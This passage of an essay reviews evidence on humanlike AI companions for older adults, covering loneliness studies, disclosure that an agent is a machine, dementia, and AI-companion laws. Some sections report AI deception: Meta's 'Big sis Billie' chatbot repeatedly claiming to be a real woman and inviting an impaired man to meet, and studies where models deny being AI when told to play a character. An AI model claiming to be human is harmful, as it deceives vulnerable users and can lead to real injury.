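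A better remedy is for the agent to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Shi and colleagues also tested this instruction on GPT-4o-mini. Its mathematics score stayed within about one percentage point of its score with minimal warmth, and it did better on general knowledge than with any other instructions they tried. An agent like this could sympathise with Margaret about her bad night and then tell her plainly not to take two tablets.

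## Does a humanlike agent relieve loneliness?

After getting a voice agent, an older woman may feel less lonely for reasons unrelated to how human it seems. It may play her old songs or make it easier to ring her sister, and she may have enjoyed the company of a researcher who spent an afternoon setting it up. The case for humanlike design needs evidence both that agents relieve loneliness and that seeming human is part of the reason. Many studies have measured loneliness, but hardly any have tested what human-likeness contributes.

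### Two reviews with different answers

Two 2026 reviews pooled earlier studies and reached different conclusions. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Ten had usable loneliness scores from before and after people received an agent. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) includes only randomised trials, which assign people by chance to an agent or a control group. Three of its eight trials measured loneliness, with 95 people in the agent groups and 95 in the control groups.

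| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of loneliness pooled | 10 | 3 |
| What they compared | The same people before and after | People with the agent and a control group |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.35 less lonely | 0.67 less lonely |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.18 to 0.52 less lonely | 2.57 less lonely to 1.23 more lonely |

Satake and colleagues found a mild to moderate improvement, and loneliness did not get worse in any of the ten studies. Gou and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but their estimate is the larger of the two and its interval includes the figure of 0.35, so the reviews don't contradict each other. Three trials could not distinguish a large benefit from a large harm, so they don't show that agents have no effect.

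### Why people might have felt better anyway

If researchers invite the residents of a retirement complex to try a voice agent, some may sign up in a bad month, after a fall or a funeral. Many of them would feel better by the second questionnaire even without the agent. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group that joins when its loneliness scores are unusually high tends to score closer to average the next time.

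The size of the effect depends on how far above average the group starts (*d*, in standard deviations) and on the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions (*r*). The expected fall is roughly:

*d* × (1 − *r*)

None of the studies reported *r*, the correlation between loneliness scores before and after the intervention, so Satake and colleagues assumed a value of 0.5. If that is right, a group that started 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than average would improve by 0.35 through regression to the mean alone, which equals the entire pooled effect. If loneliness is more stable and *r* is 0.8, the same group would improve by only 0.14. Some studies also recruited people because they lived alone, whether or not they were lonely, which leaves less room for regression to the mean. Regression probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

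A control group solves this problem because its members' scores also drift back towards average. It can also account for the attention participants get from researchers, provided both groups get the same amount. Most of the studies in Satake and colleagues' review had no control group, and the few controlled trials they cite found small differences between groups. None of the 17 studies kept outcome assessors from knowing who had used the agent. Participants usually rated their own loneliness, and someone who has just received a free device may want to say it helped.

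### Why three trials give such a wide interval

Gou and colleagues' trials had control groups, but there were too few trials. A 95% confidence interval extends the same multiple of the standard error above and below the estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the whole exercise. With a very large number of trials, the multiple is 1.96.

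Gou and colleagues used a more cautious method, the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which accounts for how much the trials' results differ. Its multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which are one fewer than the number of trials, so three trials give a multiplier of 4.30. The interval extends 1.90 on either side of −0.67, where a minus sign means less lonely, so the standard error must be about 1.90 ÷ 4.30 = 0.44. The table uses that standard error throughout and changes only the multiplier.

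| Number of trials | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | 95% interval around −0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | −2.57 to 1.23 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | −1.90 to 0.56 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | −1.67 to 0.33 |
| Very many | Very many | 1.96 | −1.54 to 0.20 |

The large multiplier is reasonable because three results give a poor idea of how much trials of this kind vary. Two of them might agree by luck and make the evidence look more consistent than it is. Even the smaller multiplier of 1.96 would leave zero inside the interval. The three results also differed greatly, and Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation between them reflects something other than chance, such as differences in the devices or the people.

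### What participants were using

The trials differed so much that it is hard to say what their average describes.

| Trial | Participants | What the agent group used |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | 118 people with mild dementia | Paro, the robotic seal, in weekly group sessions |
| Britain, 2022 | 33 care-home residents | A robot designed to suit their culture, for two weeks |
| United States, 2025 | 50 people, average age 79 | Alexa, in daily routines for 12 weeks |

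Paro doesn't talk. The American trial tested a voice agent in people's homes, but its control group also used Alexa. The pooled figure therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an older person would be less lonely with a voice agent at home than without one.

The 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review also tested a mix of devices: nine used robots, four voice assistants, two on-screen characters and two chatbots. Besides talking, the devices set riddles, encouraged exercise, helped with online shopping and, in some cases, made video calls. Only one study used a large language model, comparing ChatGPT with mindfulness, and it was left out of the pooled figure because its paper did not report the necessary averages. The search ended in November 2024. Newer systems have barely reached the trial stage. For example, *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health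 in Older Adults* (2025) reports a feasibility study of an AI telephone companion, with 28 people enrolled, mostly from care facilities.

The average improvement in loneliness was 0.48 standard deviations in the four robot studies and 0.27 in the six studies of other agents. Satake and colleagues suggest that a robot's gaze, movement and expressions may lead users to see it as humanlike and so find it better company. They present this as an idea to test, since the interval for robots runs from 0.02 to 0.94, which includes the 0.27 for other agents.

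A robot can also be good company without resembling a person. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, another systematic review, describes a robotic parrot that hatched from an egg and grew into an adult. Loneliness scores differed significantly between people who had the parrot and a control group. If robots do work better than speakers, this could be because people can hold them, watch them move or look after them.

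### The Nebraska Echo studies

A team at the University of Nebraska has done the most to test whether treating a voice agent as human helps. For *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (2021), Jones, Hanus and colleagues gave Amazon Echoes to 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone in an independent living facility. For the first four weeks, participants had to use the Echo at least five times a day, choosing from a list of 100 commands. They averaged 18 uses a day in that period and 10 a day over the next four weeks, when there was no minimum.

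Average loneliness fell from 2.22 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the study had no control group. Although it lasted eight weeks, the researchers measured loneliness only at the start and after four weeks, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement lasted once people could use the Echo freely.

The researchers also found 901 remarks in the recordings in which participants treated Alexa like a person. They sorted these into greetings, polite requests, reactions to what Alexa said, and comments or questions addressed to "you". One participant said, "Alexa, I have been ignoring you, I'm sorry," and another, while leaving, told Alexa it was in charge of the cat.

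People who greeted Alexa more often became less lonely over the four weeks, while the other kinds of remark did not predict any change. People who were lonelier at the start also greeted Alexa more. The researchers conclude that anthropomorphism may help relieve loneliness.

The second result suggests another explanation for the first. The loneliest participants had the most room to improve and were the most likely to regress towards the mean. They also said good morning to Alexa most often, so greetings would predict improvement even if they had no effect on it. The analysis controlled for computer and app use but not for starting loneliness, and it used six predictors for only 16 people.

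A greeting also doesn't show that someone thinks of Alexa as a person. The researchers counted "Alexa, what can you do for me?" as an anthropomorphic remark, although it is an ordinary way to ask what a device does. People may say good night to a speaker for the same reason that Nass's students were influenced by being on a team with a computer, without believing anything false about it.

A related analysis suggests that any benefit may not come from conversation. Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, studied 15 people who used an Echo for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it improved more (a correlation of 0.46), but those who said more words to it did not (−0.10). The first correlation was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in only one direction.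 Time with the device may also include listening to music, which people would enjoy just as much if Alexa had an electronic voice.

Many of these people were probably also in the earlier study, since the age range is identical and the average loneliness scores almost match. Satake and colleagues treat the two as separate studies, so their average may count some people twice. That average changed little when they left out any one study.

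A later study by the same team, *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), compared the Echo Dot, which has only a speaker, with the Echo Show, which also has a screen. The 34 participants were aged 50 to 98, with an average age of 77, and lived alone in independent living facilities. Eighteen received a Dot and 16 received a Show. They were to use it for at least 30 minutes a day for 12 weeks, following a programme of greetings, jokes, riddles, meditation, music, games and calls to people they already knew.

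Loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 4 across both groups. The median fall was 0.45 for participants who used Alexa on an Echo Show, which has a screen, and 0.15 for those without a screen. The researchers suggest that pictures and sound together are easier to take in, and that facial expressions and body language create a stronger sense of presence. But Alexa has no face on an Echo Show, so the expressions that helped may have been those of relatives on video calls. In that case, the agent helped by connecting people to other humans.

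Everyone in the same facility also received the same kind of Echo. If one facility held more social events that spring, its residents might have improved more with either device. Because every participant had an Echo, the overall fall in loneliness could have the same explanations as the fall in the earlier study.

### A trial in which both groups used Alexa

The American trial in Gou and colleagues' review came from some of the same researchers. Shade, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*. The 50 participants, 44 of them women, were 65 to 98 years old, lived alone and had chronic pain. They were to say "Alexa, start my routine" to an Echo Dot twice a day for 12 weeks.

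| Part of the routine | Standard group | Enhanced group |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Good morning" | "Hi there, Jim" |
| Meditation | General | Chosen for the type and place of the person's pain |
| Music | General | The person's favourite style or artist |
| Jokes and games | General | Chosen to suit the person's taste |

The enhanced routine was friendlier, but it was also better suited to each person. A woman who loves hymns may feel better after hearing them, regardless of how Alexa addresses her. The enhanced group also started 75% of their routines, compared with 60% in the standard group, so any extra benefit could have come from using the Echo more often.

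The summary of the results in USC's *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025) is unclear about which groups became less lonely. It says that both groups became significantly less lonely, then adds that the enhanced group did, as if the standard group had not.

A statistically significant fall in loneliness in only the enhanced group would not show that its routine worked better. Suppose its loneliness score fell by 4 points, give or take 3, while the standard group's fell by 3 points, give or take 3.5. Only the first fall would be significant, but the difference between the groups would be just one point, which could easily be chance. Testing whether the enhanced routine worked better requires comparing the two falls directly. If both groups improved by about the same amount, the personal greetings and tailored content added little. The trial also had no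 group without Alexa, so it can't show whether Alexa itself helped.

### Company, or something to do

A much larger trial suggests that friendly talk may not be the most effective remedy for loneliness, even when a person provides it, although supporters of companion agents usually assume that lonely people need somebody to talk to. According to Psychiatric News' *Brief lay delivered phone interventions can reduce loneliness among older adults*, researchers in Hong Kong assigned 1,151 older adults to one of three kinds of telephone session. Trained lay counsellors encouraged some to take up meaningful activities, taught others mindfulness, and gave the rest friendly emotional support and information. Each person had eight half-hour sessions over four weeks.

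A year later, people who had learned mindfulness or planned activities were less lonely on two scales than those who had received befriending. The befriending callers were real people, so an agent indistinguishable from a human caller might still be less helpful than a well-planned course. The trial had no group without calls, so it doesn't show that befriending is useless.

Gou and colleagues found a similar pattern for depression. Agents that led structured mental exercises reduced depressive symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations, while those designed for companionship reduced them by 0.07, which was not significant. These results are for depression rather than loneliness, and the two sets of trials differed in other ways. But a designer who wants to help lonely users might do better to have the agent give them something worthwhile to do than to make it sound more sympathetic.

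### ElliQ and Hyodol in people's homes

In 2023, New York's state ageing office announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among users of ElliQ, a companion robot it had given to hundreds of older residents. The figure more plausibly refers to the share of users who said that ElliQ had made them less lonely. A literal 95% reduction would mean that loneliness had almost disappeared, a far larger effect than any in the two reviews.

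The office was a partner of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, so the figure is closer to a supplier's claim than to an independent evaluation. Asking people whether ElliQ has helped also encourages more generous answers than a loneliness questionnaire that doesn't mention it. Residents who disliked the robot may have returned it before anyone asked them about it. The figure is reasonable evidence that many people who kept ElliQ were pleased with it, but it can't show how lonely they would have been without it.

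Hyodol, the Korean talking doll, is also widely used. *In Ageing South Korea, AI Companion Dolls Help Lonely Seniors Battle Isolation* (Devadasan, 2026) reports that about 14,500 of the dolls are in homes and care facilities across South Korea. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone south of Seoul, has one that greets her when she comes home and reminds her to eat and take her medicine. She says it has brought structure and companionship to her days. The number of dolls shows that people and public agencies are willing to acquire them, but neither that number nor one owner's account shows how much loneliness the dolls relieve.

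In one of the two Hyodol studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, users spontaneously called the doll a "grandchild" or "companion". Satake and colleagues suggest that this personification may have made the doll more helpful. If so, its appeal may come partly from letting people look after something, as the woman in Turkle's nursing home looked after Paro. An agent that sounds like a capable adult would not give them that opportunity, however natural its voice.

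### Less lonely users and lonelier dependent users

The studies so far mostly gave people a device, but one survey asked about AI that older people were already using for company. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, in southern China, between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used AI in the past three months for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. The survey doesn't report whether they spoke or typed.

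Users were less lonely than non-users, scoring 5.01 against 5.87 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, even though they had fewer friends and relatives to rely on. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement and other differences, the gap was widest among people with the fewest human contacts.

| Human contacts score (0–30) | Loneliness of nonusers | Loneliness of users | Difference |
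|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | 0.67 |

This is consistent with AI helping most when people have nobody else to talk to. But people with many contacts were less lonely to begin with, so there was less room for a difference.

The researchers measured everything at one point in time, so they can't tell whether loneliness fell after people began using AI. People who were already less lonely may have been more willing to try it. The definition of a user also favours AI. Somebody who tried a chatbot last year, found it hollow and gave up would count as a nonuser. If she is still lonely, she raises the nonusers' average loneliness score.

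The survey may also have missed the people critics worry about most, those who have stopped going out because they would rather stay at home with a chatbot. The researchers recruited participants in person at community health centres and related activities, where such people are less likely to be.

Among the 168 users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. They rated their agreement with four statements about dependence, such as finding it hard to stop talking to AI or feeling unsettled when it was unavailable. Each extra point on this five-point scale went with 0.75 points more loneliness. A user who scored 4 would therefore be about 1.5 points lonelier than one who scored 2, which is more than the average gap between users and nonusers.

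How often people used AI had no significant association with loneliness once the researchers took dependence into account. Frequency of use doesn't distinguish a woman who talks to a chatbot every evening because she enjoys it from one who does so because she can't calm down without it.

Dependence may make people lonelier if it discourages them from seeking human company. Loneliness may also make people dependent, or a third cause, such as depression, could produce both. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to follow people from before they first used AI and record changes in loneliness, dependence and contact with others. The researchers also wrote the four statements themselves and have not yet tested them against an established measure.

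### Does an agent take the place of people?

The argument that machines will replace human care implies that users will see less of other people, but studies of older users have hardly tested this. None of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review included a validated measure of social isolation, and the Guangzhou survey did not ask whether people's contacts had changed since they began using AI. Participants in the Nebraska comparison of Echoes reported more social support after 12 weeks, but their daily programme included instructions to call friends and family.

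A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in 2025, measured both loneliness and contact with other people, though in adults generally, not only older ones. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to typed chat, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

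At first, ChatGPT's voices seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Heavier users of every version were lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less with other people.

Participants chose how long to talk with the voice the researchers assigned them. People who were becoming lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT more, so the trial can't show that heavy use drove them away from others. It also had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it can't show how participants would have fared without it.

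The results may not carry over to older people living alone. A 40-year-old who spends an hour with ChatGPT may be giving up time with friends, while a housebound woman of 85 may only be giving up television. She may also have fewer ways to replace the agent if its maker withdraws it, which makes dependence a more serious risk for her even if the agent displaces less human contact.

### Has anyone tested human-likeness by itself?

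To show that a humanlike manner relieves loneliness, researchers would have to compare two agents that differ only in how humanlike their manner is. In all the studies that come closest, the agents also differed in other ways.

| Comparison | What might seem more human | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and enhanced Alexa routines | A greeting by name | Music, games, jokes and meditation |
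| Echoes with and without a screen | Faces on the screen | Video calls and where participants lived |
| Robots and other agents | A body that moves | Nearly everything, including the participants |
| ChatGPT's neutral and engaging voices | A more expressive manner | Possibly the wording of its replies |

The ChatGPT trial is the best of these because both voices used the same system and participants were randomly assigned to one of them. But the neutral voice still sounded human, so the trial compared two humanlike agents, and it did not focus on older people. MeBo was tested without a plainer version for comparison, and its testers' loneliness did not change significantly in one session. No study here gave one group of older people a humanlike companion and another group a plainly artificial one with the same memory, questions and activities.

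Such a trial would have to be large. It would need roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.35, the whole effect in Satake and colleagues' review, would require about 130 people per group. The difference between two versions of a good companion is likely to be smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would require about 400 per group. The studies in the review had a median of 18 people using an agent.

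Companies and public agencies that already supply thousands of companions could find 800 willing users. They could add a third group that waited six months for its agent, to test whether either version was better than none. They would also need to count visits and phone calls. And they would need to ask people how they felt during a week without the agent, because a loneliness score taken while it is working would not measure how much they had come to depend on it.

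## Does telling users it is a machine prevent deception?

Suppose a clinic's voice agent calls Margaret about her blood pressure and she thinks it is a nurse. If it says "I'm an automated assistant", it corrects a false belief. She already knows that the voice agent on her kitchen counter is a machine, so a reminder would not correct a false belief, but it might change how much she trusts the agent or how attached she feels to it. A sentence on page nine of the terms of service may satisfy a rule, but it probably has none of these effects.

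Disclosure also leaves alone the false belief that worries the Sharkeys, that the machine is fond of its user.

### Mistaking a machine for a person

People can mistake even simple systems for humans. Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, studied 92 American women aged 26 to 70 who had exchanged text messages about heart attacks with a program. It introduced itself as HeartBot but never said that it was AI. When the researchers asked the women who had been texting them, 31 said it was a human.

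The researchers had written HeartBot's messages in advance, so it was far less fluent than a current language model. The women who took it for a person were no older on average than the others, but they rated its messages as more humanlike (5.7 against 4.9 out of 7). The survey came four to six weeks after the conversation and offered only two answers, so some women may have forgotten or guessed. The study shows that a name ending in "Bot" is not enough to prevent every mistake, but it can't show how many a clear notice would prevent, because no group received one.

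A telephone call has no screen to show a label saying that the speaker is AI, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model can leave the label out. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, therefore propose that the model itself should admit to being AI whenever a user asks. They tested whether existing models do this in 7,000 text exchanges and 42,000 spoken ones. With an ordinary instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", models often admitted it. They admitted it much less often when told to play a character, such as a woman called Jane, and hardly ever when told to hide what they were. Rates also varied between companies, and between speech and text.

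Requiring an agent to say it is a machine when asked protects only people who think to ask, and a user who believes she is talking to a nurse is unlikely to ask whether the nurse is human. The rule also depends on which questions require disclosure. Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role. They would let an agent answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because the user may have chosen that role-play. "Are you my daughter?" is also about a relationship, but a woman with dementia may sincerely want to know who is speaking. An agent for older users should treat it as a question about identity.

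### Telling people what they already know

段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that disclosure also reduces attachment, because people who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent on it. They offer no evidence for this, and evidence from elsewhere is mostly discouraging.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on feeling heard. AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human replies, but participants rated a reply lower if they believed AI had written it. Accurate labels removed the AI's advantage, so participants felt equally heard by both.

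Knowing that a chatbot is AI doesn't stop it from changing people's minds. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that chatbots reduced these beliefs even though people perceived them as AI. That change was for the better, but a chatbot selling funeral plans might be just as persuasive.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine also doesn't prevent affection. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" to describe users who know that a chatbot can't care about them but still feel connected to it. One user of the companion app Replika said that their chatbot made them happy even though they knew "in the back of my head that she's an AI", so a reminder would tell them nothing new.

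Reminders may have more effect on trust. For *CompanionSim* (2026), Anthis, Díaz and Shelby had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot, then asked 628 Americans to rate them, followed by 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. Readers liked the chatbot less, and had less confidence in its competence, when it mentioned being an AI. But they also reacted badly when it acted like a companion, such as by claiming feelings or a bond with the user, and older readers reacted worse than younger ones. All of them were reading typed conversations they had not taken part in, so people might react differently to a reminder spoken by a familiar voice agent.

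In an opinion article of February 2026, the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated, compulsory reminders may not help people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may distress those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The danger depends on the timing. A widow who has just said she has nobody left to talk to may take "I'm not a person" as confirmation, but the same words after a weather forecast would hardly matter. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide after writing of wanting to join a chatbot in its own reality, as UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports. The case is a reason to worry about what a reminder suggests to someone in despair, but it doesn't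 show that a reminder caused the death. Both researchers say the best wording and timing are still unknown.

Older people took part in the CompanionSim ratings, and HeartBot's users included some women in their sixties. But neither study repeatedly reminded older users of a voice agent that it was a machine and then measured their beliefs, trust or attachment. It is therefore unclear whether reminders have little effect, as Nass's theory implies, or a larger one, as Epley and colleagues' theory implies. Intuition Robotics could test this fairly cheaply by varying how often ElliQ reminds its owners that it is an AI and comparing the owners on these measures a few months later.

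People who already know they are talking to a machine may find it more useful to be told who can receive what they say. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes an older woman who trusted a voice device more than she trusted many people, and would have let it watch over her while she slept. She thought of it as a single, non-judgemental listener. The researchers used cards to show her who else might receive what she told it, such as the technology company, app developers or a relative who had set up the account. She then decided which of these uses were acceptable. She is only one participant, but being told "I am an AI" would not have helped her make those decisions.

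### Eight people with early dementia

A notice is less reliable for users with dementia, who may forget it. In the most relevant study, *MindTalker*, Xygkou, Ang and colleagues (2024) built a talking iPhone and iPad app on GPT-4 with the help of dementia therapists, and gave it to eight British people aged 59 to 81 for a month. Seven had a diagnosis of early-stage dementia, most often Alzheimer's disease, and one had memory problems but no diagnosis. Each chose a male or female voice with a British or American accent, and uploaded at least 20 photographs for the agent to ask about.

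Some of the therapists had worried about having people with dementia talk to a fictitious "person". The researchers told all eight participants that MindTalker was an algorithm, to prevent confusion and distress and keep their expectations realistic.

In the interviews afterwards, several participants clearly still knew that the agent was a machine. One woman thought she had limited the conversation "because I knew it was a bot". Another called the agent Caroline and liked that it never complained when she repeated herself, but she also explained that it was "pulling information" from the web. Like the Replika user, she could enjoy its company while understanding roughly how it worked.

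Participants knew the agent was a machine but still wanted it to be more like a person. One wanted to ask where it lived. Another had shown it pictures of her dogs and was disappointed that it never said anything like "Oh, I've got a dog." Xygkou and colleagues conclude that people with dementia need more humanlike agents, but warn against giving an agent an invented life. Users might feel deceived if they found out, and those who couldn't tell it was invented would be easy to exploit.

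Replacing the invented dog with more interest in the user's real ones may not be enough, because participants also complained that MindTalker asked one similar question after another. They wanted the agent to contribute something too, which it can do without lying. It could say that spaniels were bred to flush out birds, or play a song from the year of the photograph. One participant suggested something similar when he asked for "interesting stories" that he didn't have to prompt.

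The study is weak evidence that disclosure prevents deception in people with dementia. Every participant was told what MindTalker was, so there is no comparison group. Relatives or carers helped throughout and could repeat the explanation. Five of the eight participants used the agent for less than an hour over the month, which is not long enough to become confused about it or dependent on it. Participants also had to be well enough to consent, so the study leaves out the people most likely to forget what they had been told.

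Consent has the same weakness as disclosure, because the user may forget it. A woman may agree to an agent in March and not know in June why there is a voice in her kitchen. But her son can watch how she reacts when it speaks and unplug it if she seems frightened. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, note that researchers have only begun to study informed consent and emotional dependence in this group. They want companions for people with dementia to disclose what they are, limit use, pass problems to a human, and check for signs of dependence. The last three measures don't rely on the user's memory.

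### When the chatbot contradicts the label

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York to meet at. His family tried to keep him at home, but he fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

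The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. According to Reuters, Billie's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. After that, the only statements he saw about what Billie was came from Billie, and they were false.

This was a single case in a text chat, so it can't show how often such things happen or whether a voice would have made it worse. It does show that a label may achieve little when the agent claims to be human. A rule that an agent must never make that claim, or invite anyone to meet it, would have addressed the danger more directly than a larger label. The problem could be harder to detect with a voice agent, because a spoken notice is gone once the agent has said it.

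### Comforting untruths and relatives' voices

A woman with dementia asks when her husband will be home. He died ten years ago. Some carers would tell her so, because she has a right to the truth and may find out anyway. Others would say that he is at work, because the truth would make her grieve as if hearing it for the first time, and she would then forget and ask again. Many try to avoid both answers by replying to the feeling behind the question or getting her to talk about him. *What Is Truth?* (2016), an inquiry into this dispute by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, advised carers to begin as close to the whole truth as possible and to move away from it only when the truth would cause distress.

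The case for untruths is weaker when a machine tells them. A nurse who says "He's at work" can see whether the woman relaxes or goes to wait by the door, and can change her approach. A voice agent may not detect that she has left her chair. It could give the same answer every evening for a year, and contradict a daughter who had gently told her the truth that morning. Omidi and colleagues warn that chatbots that agree too readily may reinforce delusions. But an agent would never answer impatiently when she asks for the twentieth time, as a tired carer might. It could ask, "What did Tom like for his supper?" That question is kind, requires no lie, and doesn't depend on her remembering that the agent is a machine.

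Imitating a relative's voice creates a stronger illusion. In the smart home described earlier, the daughter had really said the words that sent her father back to bed. A synthetic copy of her voice can say things she never said and may not know about, such as a promise to visit on Sunday. Developers have already moved in this direction. Omidi and colleagues describe MemoryCompanion, a system for people with Alzheimer's disease that combines a language model with a personalised face and voice to seem more familiar, but no trial has tested it.

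A copy of her daughter's voice might calm a mother when a stranger's voice would frighten her, and she may still recognise it after she has forgotten what the agent is. For the same reason, disclosure is least likely to work with a familiar voice. If it says "I am a computer program", she may conclude that her daughter is joking or ill. The family could use the copied voice only for short messages that the daughter has approved, such as a bedtime reading, and avoid open conversation. The daughter has to consent, and ideally the mother would have agreed while she could still understand the idea. In a survey by Berridge and colleagues, most American respondents said they would be uncomfortable being allowed to think a companion was human, so families shouldn't assume that she would have said yes.

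China's draft rules of December 2025 would have banned companies from simulating an older user's relatives, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final rules prohibit virtual relatives only for minors. The draft ban would have protected an older user from a simulated grandson who asks for money, but it would also have prevented bedtime reading by a simulated relative.

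A second Chinese draft, on "digital humans", would cover part of the gap. As 段 and colleagues describe it, a company would need separate consent to build a copy of someone from their sensitive personal data, and would have to delete the copy if that person withdrew consent. The draft also includes rules on using the likenesses of the dead. The copy would have to carry a visible label at all times, but someone hearing it through a speaker would not see the label.

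### When the service ends or the owner dies

People who know that their companion is a machine may still not realise that it depends on a company's servers. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would stop working as a result. An older person's companion could stop working in the same way, or an update could change its voice and manner.

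Researchers can measure how much losing an AI companion matters to users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated each week how sad they were that their conversations with an AI had finished. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and let them choose whether to say goodbye before leaving. The same questions would be worth asking older people who have had a companion for two years, preferably before a service actually shuts down.

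If the company closes, the dispute over telling untruths to someone with dementia could arise again. When she keeps asking where the voice has gone, her family must either explain each time that the company has closed or say that the voice is on holiday. A company could make the loss easier by giving several months' notice and gradually reducing the number of conversations. It could also tell buyers at the start what will happen if it fails.

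When the owner dies first, someone has to decide what happens to everything the agent has stored. MeBo's testers already disagreed about what their daughters should hear. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is working with older people to study what to do with companion robots and their owners' secrets after a death. "We don't know the answers," she told Sweatman (2026) in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*. For now, a company could ask each owner during setup whether to delete the record or pass it on, and to whom.

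### What the laws require

New York and California passed laws on AI companions in 2025. The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems of all kinds, while China has written rules specifically for humanlike services.

| Law | In force since | When users must be told | Provision for older people | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
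| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human | None | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Accessible notices | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Does not concern notices | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
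| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | During use, and again if the user seems dependent | Guidance, warnings and help | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

New York's law covers an agent that remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeps up a personal conversation. ElliQ seems to fit this description, while a speaker that only answers questions does not. The notice that the agent is a machine may be spoken or written, so it is unclear whether a line in a phone app would be enough for someone who only listens. The company must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

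California has a similar requirement about suicide, but companies must disclose that the agent is a machine only if a reasonable person would be misled. If a voice agent is obviously artificial to most people, the company may not have to say so to a user with dementia who thinks it is her sister. Companies must give regular reminders only to users they know are minors. The law also exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, provided it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response. The old Alexa probably qualified, but makers may find the exemption harder to claim now that language models let speakers remember and chat.

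The test in the EU's AI Act has the same weakness, because a company need not disclose what is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Act's preamble asks companies to consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is also meant for them. A maker of companions for people with dementia would therefore find it hard to justify not disclosing by arguing that an ordinary adult would have known it was a machine. But one notice at the first interaction may be enough to comply, and a user with dementia could forget it by the evening.

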